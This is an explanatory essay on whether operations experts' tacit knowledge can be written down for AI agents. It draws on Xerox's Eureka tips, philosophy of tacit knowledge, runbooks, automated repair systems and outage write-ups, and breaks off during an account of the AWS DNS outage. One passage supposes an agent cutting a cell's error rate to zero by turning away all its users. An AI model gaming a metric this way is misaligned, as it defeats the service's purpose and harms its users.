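In the mid-1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre PARC, studied the technicians who repaired the company's machines. According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), Xerox's official position was that technicians only needed to know how to read and how to use hand tools, because the service manual would direct everything else. Its diagnostic pages were decision trees that told the technician what to test and which part to replace. But *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (Geiger, 2008), a review of Orr's book, reports that only novices relied on the manuals and that others opened them as a last resort. Technicians diagnosed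 mostly by touch and sound, and told one another "war stories" about difficult repairs.

Stewart Brand retells one of these stories in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Xerox had improved a circuit board so that a short circuit in a part called a dicorotron no longer burned out the board. Instead, the machine shut down and displayed error code E053. The manual's page for E053 listed parts to replace, but not the dicorotron. If a technician kept running the machine until it had crashed enough times, a second code sometimes appeared, and the manual's page for that code led to the dicorotron. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours finding this out.

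PARC first tried to help with an expert system. When its developers showed it to technicians in 1991, the technicians called it ingenious but not much use, since it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. According to *Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011), they needed help with problems that no standard solution seemed to fit. So the team built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote themselves. Each tip gave a problem, its cause and a solution. A local expert helped to refine it, and other technicians and engineers checked it before it went out. In one signed tip about jams with coated paper, a technician advises loading the paper with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught".

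Brand reports results from France and Canada. In a French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times after two months than 40 similar technicians without it. Other measures, such as repeat visits, did not differ significantly. Xerox France then gave Eureka to all 1,300 of its technicians, who consulted it more than twice a week on average. French service results went from average or worse to between 5% and 20% better than the European average, depending on the product. In Canada, Eureka launched in 1997, soon had 1,900 checked tips, and saved 5% to 8% on maintenance. The trial is the most convincing evidence because it had a comparison group, but it was short, and the accounts come largely from people who built the system.

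The technicians could write what the manual lacked partly because they wrote after the copiers had been in use. The engineers who designed a copier wrote its manual, and they could not describe faults that appeared only after years of heavy use or a change of circuit board. Technicians also knew what their readers would already have tried, so their tips could leave out the obvious steps and describe the exception. The manual gave instructions without reasons because managers wanted uniform service from less skilled staff. One technician kept his manual clean for the inspectors and used a separate cheat sheet for difficult repairs. A runbook that a team writes before launch and never revises has much the same weakness as the manual, and the useful corrections end up in the on-call channel instead.

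Eureka left out a good deal of the war stories, though, as *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) finds by comparing Orr's account with later ones. Technicians had worked out their stories together, often in the middle of a diagnosis, and many were about handling the customer. Eureka's tips covered only technical fixes, and a worldwide database had little room for the history of a particular machine in a particular office. Cox adds that Xerox had an interest in the neater version because it was selling the software. He accepts that Eureka worked and saved money. The tips made repairs cheaper without replacing the conversations, and technicians still valued the two-way radios that Xerox had given them for talking to one another.

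### Time, credit and job security

Even experts who can explain their work may have reasons not to. destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* reports that in 1992 Eureka's main designer, Olivier Raiman, found French technicians unwilling to share tips because Xerox judged each district's performance against the others. One veteran had stopped making suggestions decades earlier, after the company published his idea under the name of the person who took his call. When Xerox France offered to pay for tips, the technicians helping to design Eureka refused because they feared that people would write more tips and worse ones. They asked for their names on the tips instead.

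Giving technicians credit for their tips did not give them time to write them. Xerox expected Canadian technicians to write and check tips on top of their normal workload. In France, about 20% of technicians supplied all the new tips in the first year, so most of the people who benefited from the tips wrote none of them.

Job security was a concern too. When the radios made technicians more efficient, head office concluded that it could employ fewer of them. The people who planned the radio project had foreseen something like this and had intended the technicians to keep any time saved. An operations engineer who suspects that an agent will take over her job has a similar reason to keep her cheat sheet to herself, and a better interview technique seems unlikely to change that.

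Agents also burden senior engineers, who have to keep giving them context, much as they would a new colleague. An agent breaks a company convention, someone corrects it, and it breaks another. *Knowledge Activation*, by Gal Bakal of Yahoo, calls this burden an "institutional knowledge tax" and proposes writing the context down once as skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Yahoo had 87 skills, and in an anonymous survey, 67 of its engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. But these are the engineers' own estimates, and they describe the benefit of using skills, not the work of writing them and keeping them current. The people best able to do that work are the same senior engineers who already supply the context.

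### When a model explains the expert

Interviewing experts might not be necessary. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model examples of what experts had done and asked it to write the explanation.

The task was to reply to a child who had just made a maths mistake, such as saying that 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99. Other researchers had already collected 700 tutoring exchanges that each ended in a mistake, along with the original novice tutor's reply to each and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed the tutors' reasoning into a three-step guide, which served as the human benchmark.

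Cho's team showed GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges with both replies and asked it to write a guide to the expert teachers' thinking process. For comparison, they also had it write one guide without seeing any exchanges and another from the exchanges but limited to three steps. They tested every guide in two ways. GPT-4o used the guides to reply to 122 student mistakes it had not seen, and 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring read one guide or none and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o then graded all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and graded its own for sounding human as well.

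| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, no exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from exchanges, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's guide from exchanges, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the last guide, novices scored about as well as the experts. That guide beat the interview-based one by 0.25 points for GPT-4o and 0.52 for the novices, and both differences were statistically significant. Results were unstable with only one to three exchanges, and after a certain number, further exchanges stopped helping. The main findings held when a Grok model did the grading and when two Claude models from 2025 did the whole job. They did not hold with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, whose guides were no better than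 having no guide.

The improvement was mostly in tone. Usefulness did not differ significantly between the last guide and the interview-based one in either test. The second of the eight steps in the model's guide was to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies that novices wrote with that guide began with something like "Good try". The interviewed tutors' guide also mentioned encouragement, but only among ten possible strategies and ten possible intentions. So the model's guide did better partly because it was easier to follow. When GPT-4o used general teaching tips from two college websites, it did about as well overall as with the model's guide, though its replies were less useful. The grader may also overvalue praise. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

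The paper's title therefore goes further than its evidence. With the best guide, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.68 points above the experts' own. A guide that only described what experts do should have produced replies about as good as theirs, so some of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as the model's own ability or the grader's taste. Cho and colleagues measured whether the guides help people write better replies, which doesn't show that the steps in them were the experts' actual reasons.

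This may hardly matter for a tutor, but it can in operations, because a rule that fits all the past cases may fail once circumstances change. Suppose a model reads two years of change records and finds that a senior engineer never alters the database on a Friday. The rule "No database changes on Fridays" fits every record, but her reason is that the only colleague who can undo a bad change has Fridays off. If he moves his day off to Wednesday, she will stop making changes on Wednesdays, while an agent following the rule will keep making them. Showing her the rule before the agent uses it would probably bring out the reason, because people often find it easier to correct someone else's account of their work than to give one unprompted.

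## Is there a part of this knowledge that no document can hold?

The engineer who never changes the database on a Friday could explain why in one sentence. If all unwritten knowledge were like this, we could write it down by asking enough good questions. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and management theorists have argued for decades about whether all of it is like this. They are often arguing about different claims, because "no document can hold it" can mean that the knowledge is impossible to write down, or only that nobody has found it worth the effort.

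### Learning to knead

The best-known optimist is the Japanese management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka. In *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (1994), he described four ways people turn existing knowledge into new knowledge, and thought an organisation should manage all four as a continuing cycle. The examples from operations are invented.

| Nonaka's term | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
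| Socialization | Tacit to tacit | A new engineer sits beside a veteran on call and picks up her habits |
| Externalization | Tacit to explicit | The veteran finds words for one of those habits and adds it to the runbook |
| Combination | Explicit to explicit | Someone merges the runbook with the database team's notes |
| Internalization | Explicit to tacit | The new engineer practises the procedure until he stops thinking about the steps |

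Externalization is the step that matters for agents. Nonaka thought it usually begins with a metaphor, which lets people say something about a skill before they can describe it exactly. An analogy then clarifies what the metaphor left confused, and the result is a model others can use, such as the specification of a prototype.

He and Hirotaka Takeuchi illustrated this with a bread machine in their book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). The electronics company Matsushita was developing the first fully automatic home bread maker, but the prototype's bread wasn't good enough. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel. Her loaves were quite different from his, though they used the same ingredients, and neither could explain why systematically. So Matsushita's engineers went to the hotel and kneaded dough too.

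Eventually Tanaka described the movement as a "twisting stretch". She told the engineers to make the propeller move faster or more strongly, and they adjusted it. They also added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back while the propeller turned, so that the dough stretched. After a year of trial and error, the machine kneaded well enough to sell. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that Tanaka had converted the baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

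Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, quotes the whole episode and denies that anyone converted tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. He relies on Polanyi's point that a carpenter who studies the feeling of the hammer in his palm will probably miss the nail. In Tsoukas's view, Tanaka could reflect on her kneading afterwards but could put only its technical part into words, while the rest showed in her bread. The phrase "twisting stretch" was a reminder that drew people's attention to something they had been doing, or feeling in the dough, without noticing it.

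The engineers' visits to the hotel support Tsoukas. If Tanaka had only sent the two words to engineers who had never touched dough, they would have had little idea what to build. But Matsushita only needed a machine that made acceptable bread, and a propeller and some ribs could do that without the baker's skill. So Tsoukas may be right about bakers, and a company may still have little reason to doubt that it can automate their work.

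Nonaka's theory is also weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay argues that none of the evidence for the four modes rules out simpler explanations, and that the theory leaves out inherently tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) replied to critics by placing tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether some knowledge has to stay at the tacit end.

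### What writing it down costs

The economists Cowan, David and Foray offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). According to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they set aside knowledge that people cannot articulate as "not very interesting" and asked why so much of the rest stays unwritten.

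Their answer uses the idea of a codebook, an agreed set of terms and rules that a group uses to interpret its documents. Some groups know their codebook so well that nobody opens it until there is a dispute or someone's memory fails. An observer who sees these experts working without a manual may wrongly conclude that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and his co-authors thought that many studies of tacit knowledge had made this mistake. Other groups have no codebook but could write one. For an economist, whether they should depends on the costs and benefits.

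Collins's study of the TEA laser shows that none of the British scientists could build one from the written sources of the early 1970s alone, but it doesn't show that no paper could have been enough. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, even a scientist who had already built one had trouble building a second. But the lead at the top of the laser had to be short because of its inductance, an electrical property that depends partly on a wire's length. Once someone has worked that out, it takes one line to write. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, the kind that is tacit for no deep reason.

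Writing knowledge down can still take more effort than it is worth. Kimble explains that people who start a codebook must first agree on concepts and terms, which is hard if they disagree about the work itself. Later entries take less effort, but someone has to keep each one consistent with the others. In a stable field, the effort becomes more worthwhile over time. If the knowledge depends on social relations that keep shifting, the entries keep going out of date.

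Suppose an operations team knows 500 exceptions to its runbooks, and checking that each is still correct takes half an hour a year. That comes to 250 hours, more than six weeks of one engineer's time, spent mostly on exceptions that won't come up before the next check. A sensible manager might leave many of them unwritten.

Language models change this calculation because they make writing much less work. Meta's agents, for example, produced 59 context files in one session. On the economists' view, a good deal of knowledge that wasn't worth codifying in 2000 should be worth codifying now. But someone who knows the system still has to check what the model wrote, so the models save less work than they seem to.

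The economists' argument is weakest where they set aside one category of knowledge as uninteresting, without showing that it is small or that anyone can cleanly separate it from the rest. Kimble doubts that a skill can be divided into a part to write down and a part to leave alone. He also warns that when an organisation writes down part of a skill, people may forget the rest.

### Rules for applying rules

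Ryle's chess player, who knows every maxim and still plays badly, illustrates a more general argument. Suppose a person had to consult a rule before doing anything intelligently. Choosing the right rule and seeing how it applies can also be done well or badly, so she would need a second rule for those, then a third, and would never start. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has money to lend.

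Hertzberg (2023) makes the same argument in *Acting Automatically*, using written instructions as the example. To follow a leaflet about assembling something with screws, the reader must already know what a screwdriver is and how to turn one. A second leaflet could explain that, but following it would require other skills, so eventually the reader has to be able to do something without a leaflet.

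Ludwig Wittgenstein's version concerns what it means to follow a rule correctly. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil may misread that explanation too. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* repeats an example from Collins, in which someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding a 2 each time might write 82, 822, 8222. Collins writes, "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application", and concludes that people fill this gap with tacit knowledge, which they acquire by sharing a way of life.

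That conclusion may go too far. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that, for Wittgenstein, the teacher has no fuller explanation in his head than the one he gives the pupil. A misreading is always possible, but people with the usual training don't normally misread, and for them the ordinary explanation is complete. In operations, this means that a veteran whose runbook confuses a newcomer may have written down everything she knows about the procedure. The newcomer lacks training, and questioning the veteran further won't supply it.

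Some philosophers reject Ryle's regress, which depends on the premise that using knowledge always involves stopping to consider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, without formulating any truth about doors. Carlotta Pavese suggests that a practical grasp of a task resembles a computer program, which breaks the task into operations that the system can already perform. The explanations end at those operations, because a processor needs no instructions on how to compare two numbers.

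Ryle was also less pessimistic than people tend to assume. He thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person succeeds, but he denied that hearing the statement makes someone skilled. So the regress shows that any document needs a reader who can apply it, but not that the reader has to be a person.

### Draining a cell

These arguments are easier to judge with an example. Large services often run as several *cells*, separate copies that each serve a share of the users, so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the rest. An imaginary runbook for such a service contains the rule "drain an unhealthy cell", which means moving its traffic to the others.

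The service has three cells, and each can handle 100 units of traffic. On a quiet evening the total load is 180, or 60 per cell. When one cell becomes unhealthy, the engineer drains it, and the other two carry 90 each. On a busy evening the total is 240, or 80 per cell. Draining one cell puts 120 on each of the others and overloads both. If they start to fail, an agent that keeps following the rule will drain a second cell and leave all 240 units on the last one.

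An engineer who has seen this happen will hesitate before draining a cell on a busy evening, and her colleagues may call that judgement. It is mostly arithmetic. If *n* cells are taking traffic, draining one is safe only when

load / (*n* − 1) ≤ capacity.

With three cells of capacity 100, the total load therefore can't exceed 200. A programmer can put this check into a script in a few minutes, and the script will apply it reliably at any hour. The optimists are right about this exception, which had stayed unwritten only because nobody had taken the trouble to write it down.

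The check itself can go wrong. *n* has to be the number of cells taking traffic now. If the script still uses 3 after the first drain on the quiet evening, it will calculate 90 again and approve a second drain, which puts 180 on the remaining cell. If the evening peak is still to come, the load has to include the traffic expected over the next hour. And if one customer's requests are crashing the cell, draining it sends those requests to the healthy cells and may crash them too, however much capacity they have. A programmer can code all these cases once someone has thought of them. The regress argument implies that the list of cases will always be incomplete, but not whether a missing case will come up every week or once in ten years.

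The word "unhealthy" is harder to define. A threshold such as an error rate above 2% for five minutes could miss a cell that returns no errors but shows customers yesterday's prices, and it might flag a healthy cell because one customer's program keeps requesting a page that doesn't exist. A low error rate also isn't the real aim. Collins remarks that a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, and that this would be wrong by the standards of the community of fighters. An agent could similarly reduce a cell's errors to zero by turning away all its users. Experienced engineers share a sense of what the service is for and how much trouble its users will tolerate, and they adjust that sense when the users or the service change.

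On the busy evening, a good engineer would notice that she doesn't have to move everything. The two healthy cells have room for 20 more units each, so she can move 40 of the sick cell's 80 units and leave the rest. She then has to decide whose traffic to move. The company ranks paying customers above free ones, but she moves the traffic of a charity on the free plan because it is holding its yearly fundraising broadcast tonight, while the largest paying customer is only running a test.

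The ranking could have had a column for special events, and perhaps one will be added. But quite possibly nobody at the company had ever considered whether a charity's one big night should come before a paying customer's ordinary one. In that case no interview could have extracted the answer, because there wasn't one. Cowan and his co-authors allow for this. In Kimble's summary, groups rely on unspoken agreement until a dispute arises, and then someone with authority may settle it and write the rule. On the busy evening, the engineer on call has to decide, and her colleagues tell her the next morning whether they agree.

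### Skills that nobody has stated

So far, codifying a skill has meant finding words or rules for it, but machine learning doesn't require that. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used "Polanyi's paradox" to mean the difficulty of automating work that people do without knowing how they do it, since a programmer can't write down steps that nobody can state. He wrote that engineers can get around this by simplifying the machine's surroundings until it needs little judgement, or by letting it infer the skill from examples. He noted a worry that learning machines might get things right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

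Cycling shows the difference between stating a skill and acquiring it. According to Polanyi's formula for staying upright, a rider leaning by an angle α at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α. Nobody rides by working this out, but Collins, in a passage that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. A robot could also learn to balance through practice, without being given the formula.

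A team could treat "unhealthy" in the same way. Its engineers label two years of graphs "drain" or "leave", and a model learns to sort new graphs as they would, although nobody has defined the word. Labelled data counts as codified knowledge, but it isn't a document that a colleague could read and correct. The model may also learn the wrong rule. If every drain in the records happened on a quiet evening, the examples fit the rule "always drain", and a model trained only on them would overload the service at 240. A language model trained on a lot of writing about capacity planning would probably identify this risk, but it still couldn't account for the charity unless someone had mentioned the broadcast in a source it could access.

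*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks rather than what people know about them. He counts building a machine that does a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit, so on his account a typist's skill becomes less tacit when someone elsewhere builds a typing machine, even if she never hears of it. The objection seems fair, but a classification of tasks may be more useful to a company deciding what to hand over to agents.

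The hardest test for machine learning is collective knowledge, which Collins thought beyond machines for the foreseeable future. The blog Knowledge Problem (2010), in its account of his 2010 book, uses cycling as an example. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic depends on unspoken conventions that vary between places and change over time, which the blog calls "unknowable to any entity but humans". Driverless taxis now carry passengers through traffic in several cities. They have help from detailed maps and remote human advisers, but the taxis plainly handle enough of those conventions to complete most journeys.

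Collins was more careful than the blog. By "as far as we can foresee" he meant that small steps from present knowledge wouldn't lead to a scientific explanation of social life, and he allowed that some genius might one day find one. Language models have made a lot of progress without such an explanation. By imitating an enormous amount of text, they pick up many conventions that nobody listed for them.

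In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would become fluent in a natural language unless it was fully part of human society. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), written after ChatGPT appeared, he acknowledged startling improvements in how machines handle language but argued that learning from the internet is not socialisation. A model has had no upbringing among people who taught it what matters, so its makers try to add the values afterwards. He thought that later systems might acquire an equivalent of that upbringing.

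That considerable retreat was justified, because fluent conversation depends on many shared conventions, and a machine that manages it must have acquired much of what Collins had considered out of reach. *The Relic Condition* found that AI systems built from scholars' publications reconstruct mostly relational knowledge. This gives him some support, but the finding concerns what texts by individual scholars reveal.

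An operations team leaves far less text to learn from than the many millions of speakers of a language do. A team of eight engineers may settle its view of risky Friday changes through two conversations and a disapproving look. A model can accurately predict how engineers in general view Friday changes and still be wrong about this team.

### Impossible, or only expensive?

Ryle and Wittgenstein show that no document can supply all the skill needed to use it. This limit applies to newly hired engineers as much as to agents. Companies train new engineers despite it and see how they do, and the same approach makes sense for agents.

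A document also can't record a decision that nobody has made. The company could have decided in advance how to rank charities, and it should probably settle more such questions than it does, but it can't foresee every conflict between its customers. A capable agent might well make a good choice on the busy evening, but more documentation won't settle whether the company wants to give an agent the authority to make it.

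Tsoukas also describes turning the whole of a person's skill into statements, which may be impossible. That should worry anyone who wants to preserve the baker's craft, but it matters less to someone building an agent, because an agent can do the job in a different way.

Once people understood the problem, they could document the laser's short lead and the capacity check. The only obstacle was the work of writing down the answer and keeping it current. The same is true of most of what the veteran knew about the staging volume. But people will reasonably leave an exception undocumented if maintaining the entry takes more work than it is ever likely to save. An agent that later needs that exception will lack it, just as it would if the exception were impossible to write down.

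Collins limited his claim about collective knowledge to what he could foresee, and the broad version has become less convincing. A local version is still plausible, in which teams change their standards faster than anyone records them, so only people who take part keep up. An organisation could test it by giving an agent a year in a team's chat channels and incident reviews, then asking both the agent and the team's veterans to choose whose traffic to move on an evening unlike any in the records.

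## What have runbooks and scripted automation achieved?

Operations teams have turned many of their runbooks into programs, and they let some of these programs repair faults without human supervision. This has worked well for recurring faults but much less well for new ones.

### From a runbook entry to an unattended repair

Suppose an online shop sends its order confirmations through a queue. The shop's website adds each email to a list, and programs called workers take emails off the list and pass them to an outside provider. One morning the list grows faster than the workers can clear it, and an alert goes off because more than 1,000 emails are waiting. The runbook entry for that alert might look like this:

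| Step | What to do | What to expect | What next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the trend | Open the queue graph | The number waiting is rising | If it is falling, look again in ten minutes |
| 2. Check the provider | Open its status page | No outage | If there is an outage, stop, because more workers won't help |
| 3. Add a worker | Run the command for adding one | The number starts to fall within five minutes | If it doesn't, add one more |
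| 4. Get help | Call the messaging team | Someone answers | Hand over |

*StepFly* (Mao and Li, 2025) says that each step typically has these four parts. It adds that an engineer can reach the end of a guide without solving the problem, since the cause may lie outside what the guide covers. Microsoft calls such entries troubleshooting guides, and Google calls them playbooks. Real Python explains that many other teams use "playbook" for a broader plan that covers a whole class of situations.

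Teams usually automate the final check first, which here is whether the number has started to fall. After that someone writes a script for adding a worker, and then puts the earlier checks into it. Once the script runs on a timer, nobody has to wake up:

```
every five minutes:
    if more than 1,000 emails are waiting and the number is not falling:
        if the provider has an outage: do nothing
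        else if this script has added fewer than 2 workers in the past hour: add 1
        else: page the messaging team
```

Google describes the same progression for database failover (switching to a standby copy when the main database fails). At first, engineers do it by hand. Then one of them keeps a script in her home directory, and later adds it to a general script that everyone uses. Eventually the database comes with its own failover script, and in the last stage it detects the problem and switches over by itself.

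The email script does everything in the table. But an engineer who followed the table would probably also glance at the emails. If a bug had put 10,000 copies of one confirmation in the queue, she would stop, whereas the script would add workers and send the duplicates faster.

### How much faster repairs became

The figure engineers quote most often comes from the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering. When a repair needs people, thinking through the best practices and recording them in a playbook beforehand "produces roughly a 3x improvement" in mean time to repair, compared with "winging it". Google presents this as its own finding but gives no data, incident count or method. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having a playbook from the effect of having thought about the problem in advance. Other writers have repeated the figure with little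 added evidence. *The anatomy of a great playbook entry*, an essay for engineers, adds its writer's own experience, and Li and colleagues cite the figure as a result that Google reports. Google also warns that no playbook can replace engineers who can think on the fly.

Microsoft has published measurements of how quickly its engineers mitigate incidents with and without troubleshooting guides. They maintain more than 50,000 guides, and over 60,000 engineers use them each month. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *AutoTSG*, tracked about 4,800 of the guides for four months, using engineers' clicks to match each guide to the incidents it was opened for. In the two most severe classes of incident, where someone is alerted at once, mitigation took 13 hours on average when engineers had opened a guide and 19 hours when they hadn't. Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *FixItFlow*,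 also studied Microsoft and report that mitigation was 2.3 times faster for incidents with a guide.

Neither result shows how much of the difference the guides caused. Engineers tend to write guides for familiar problems, which they would probably fix sooner even without a guide. Shetty and colleagues have also probably swapped the figures for the most severe class, because they give 36 hours with a guide and 2 hours without, yet describe this as an improvement.

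The gains from full automation are easier to see. In 2008 Google began moving its advertising databases onto Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines and often moves them between machines. Each time Borg moved a main database, engineers had to perform a failover, which took 30 to 90 minutes, too slow to meet the databases' availability target. In 2009 the team built a program called Decider, which completed failovers in less than 30 seconds 95% of the time. The time the team spent on routine operations fell by 95%.

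Decider worked partly because Google, in Autor's terms, simplified the machine's surroundings. Engineers had to add much more failure handling to every application that used the databases, so that the applications could tolerate short interruptions.

Facebook also turned scripts into a service. A reliability engineer at the company wrote scripts in spare moments to fix common server faults, and used the time the scripts saved to improve them. They grew into Facebook Auto-Remediation, or FBAR, which the company introduced in 2011. When a web server's disk fails, the monitoring system raises an alert and FBAR collects it. FBAR confirms the damage, takes the server out of service and requests a new part. After a technician replaces the disk, FBAR tests the server and returns it to service.

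Two engineers maintained FBAR, which by then managed more than half of Facebook's infrastructure. Facebook estimated that it did the work of about 200 system administrators. The company doesn't explain how it arrived at that number, which presumably includes work that no company would have hired 200 people to do. But FBAR did remove a whole category of work. *Fail at Scale*, an ACM Queue article from inside Facebook, reports that the only two weeks without incidents in a six-month period were the week of Christmas and the week when employees were supposed to write reviews of one another. The article explains that the infrastructure largely repaired itself when machines failed, so most of the remaining trouble came from people making changes.

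FBAR's users also discovered a limitation when they tried to do maintenance on whole racks of servers. The code for taking one server out of service looked for a replacement. When it ran for many servers in parallel, each run still found a replacement, but together the runs could use up a service's capacity. Facebook therefore added a check that enough unaffected servers would remain, much like the capacity check for draining a cell. If the check fails, the system halts the maintenance and leaves it to people, because Facebook preferred manual work to a risky large-scale operation.

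For hardware faults, the system used to try a fixed series of repairs before calling a technician, and the series was hard to modify. Meta replaced the series with rules that engineers write and a machine-learning model that predicts which repair is most likely to work, though technicians still swap the parts (Meta, 2021). Google automated much of its repair of network equipment in about a year. According to its paper *Repairing network hardware at scale with SRE principles* (2018), people still had to persuade vendors, mostly by hand, that each broken device deserved a replacement, and the company kept spare parts on site so that the automated repairs didn't have to wait.

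### Missing, wrong and outdated procedures

Shetty and colleagues also read 428 comments that engineers had left on Microsoft's guides, 367 of them with a thumbs-down. The most common complaints were about the content.

| Complaint | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Missing information, such as steps, examples or contacts | 32% |
| Broken links | 13% |
| Wrong or misleading information | 11% |
| Hard to read | 10% |
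| Empty page | 7% |
| Outdated | 7% |

People with a complaint are more likely to comment, so these shares don't measure how many of the guides are bad. They may also understate how often guides go out of date, since many of the broken links and some of the wrong steps were presumably correct when written. In a separate internal survey, though, Microsoft's engineers chose the quality and coverage of guides as the worst of 19 aspects of being on call.

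Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into cloud incidents, call such gaps in operational knowledge a leading cause of delayed mitigation. Even good guides can be hard to find. *TSG Suggester* (2026) reports that a mature service accumulates hundreds of guides, and that engineers spend a substantial part of an incident looking for the right one. ACM Queue illustrates this with a fictional new engineer called Zoë, who is woken at half past two in the morning by an alert that reads "Ragnarok job flapping". She doesn't know what it means, and her search turns up an outdated design document.

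Adding the missing information can make the other problems worse. Rees, in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, complains that engineers include so much detail, for fear of missing something, that the result is hard to search and maintain. She recommends leaving out what the team already teaches its new members. That is sensible for a team of people, but the runbook then omits the knowledge that an agent from outside won't have.

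Visser says in *The loneliness of the long distance runbook* that runbooks are always out of date unless nothing around them changes. He would rather treat a runbook as an explanation of the system with a suggested approach than as a program for people to execute. An engineer who understands why a step is there may notice when it no longer applies.

Scripts go out of date too, as Google found when it automated the setup of new clusters. At first, the teams that owned each service did this work themselves. They were slow because they fitted it in around other tasks, but they knew when something had changed and could correct their scripts. To save time, Google had a central team run everyone's scripts, and for a while the work was both fast and accurate. But the systems changed more than a thousand times a day. The central team lacked expertise in the services, and the service teams were no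 longer affected when a script broke, so nobody had much reason to keep the scripts current. The scripts began to lack steps that had become necessary, and it took some time for the resulting delays to become obvious.

Google solved this by making each service team responsible for its own automation again, this time behind a standard interface that the central system could call. The arrangement held up even as the number of teams and changes kept growing. Scripts that rarely run are harder to keep healthy, whoever owns them. A failover script that runs every few months can be broken for most of that time without anyone knowing. (Google now also has AI agents that monitor and improve its playbooks, according to Google's *AI in SRE*.)

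### An empty list that meant everything

Even an up-to-date script can be dangerous if its author didn't consider an unusual input. Google runs many small server installations around the world and had automated retiring them, which ends with wiping the machines' disks. During a routine test, the automation received two requests in a row to retire the same installation. According to Google's *Emergency Response*, on the second request the program looked up which machines were in the rack and got an empty list. The program should have rejected the list but instead passed it to the machine database as a filter. A filter with no conditions excludes nothing, so the database selected every machine in all the small installations worldwide and sent them to be wiped.

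The on-call engineers first got an alert about one installation and followed the normal procedure of moving its traffic elsewhere. Then alerts arrived from everywhere, and the engineers shut down all of the team's automation. Within an hour they had moved the traffic to Google's large installations, which a different system managed, so users mostly noticed slower responses. The engineers rebuilt the first installation within three hours and most of the lost capacity within three days. The last machines took another month or two.

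Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe what seems to be the same event, but in their version an engineer was trying to send a single rack to be wiped, and the cleanup took two days. In either version, an engineer wiping machines by hand would have looked at an empty list and concluded that there was nothing to do. Nobody had thought to put that conclusion into the code because no person would have needed to be told. An engineer working by hand also could not have wiped machines on several continents in under an hour.

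Another of Google's accidents involved an unusual setting of the kind that experienced engineers know to leave alone. To make a very large storage cluster respond faster, engineers had configured it not to use the first of the twelve disks in each machine. A year later, Google introduced automation based on the assumption that a machine with an unused first disk had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. The automation wiped all of the cluster's data at once. Google had live copies elsewhere and lost nothing permanently. Whoever wrote down the assumption had made a piece of knowledge explicit, and it was probably correct for most machines, but not for the ones in this cluster.

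### The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to a large part of the internet. One of its services is DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the database's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and uses automation to update them.

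AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two parts of this automation work. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic for each address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently so that one can fail without stopping the others. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, the following happened in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

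1. One Enactor checked its plan and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it was made, but was now badly out of date.
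5. The cleanup deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, every numeric address disappeared from the record.

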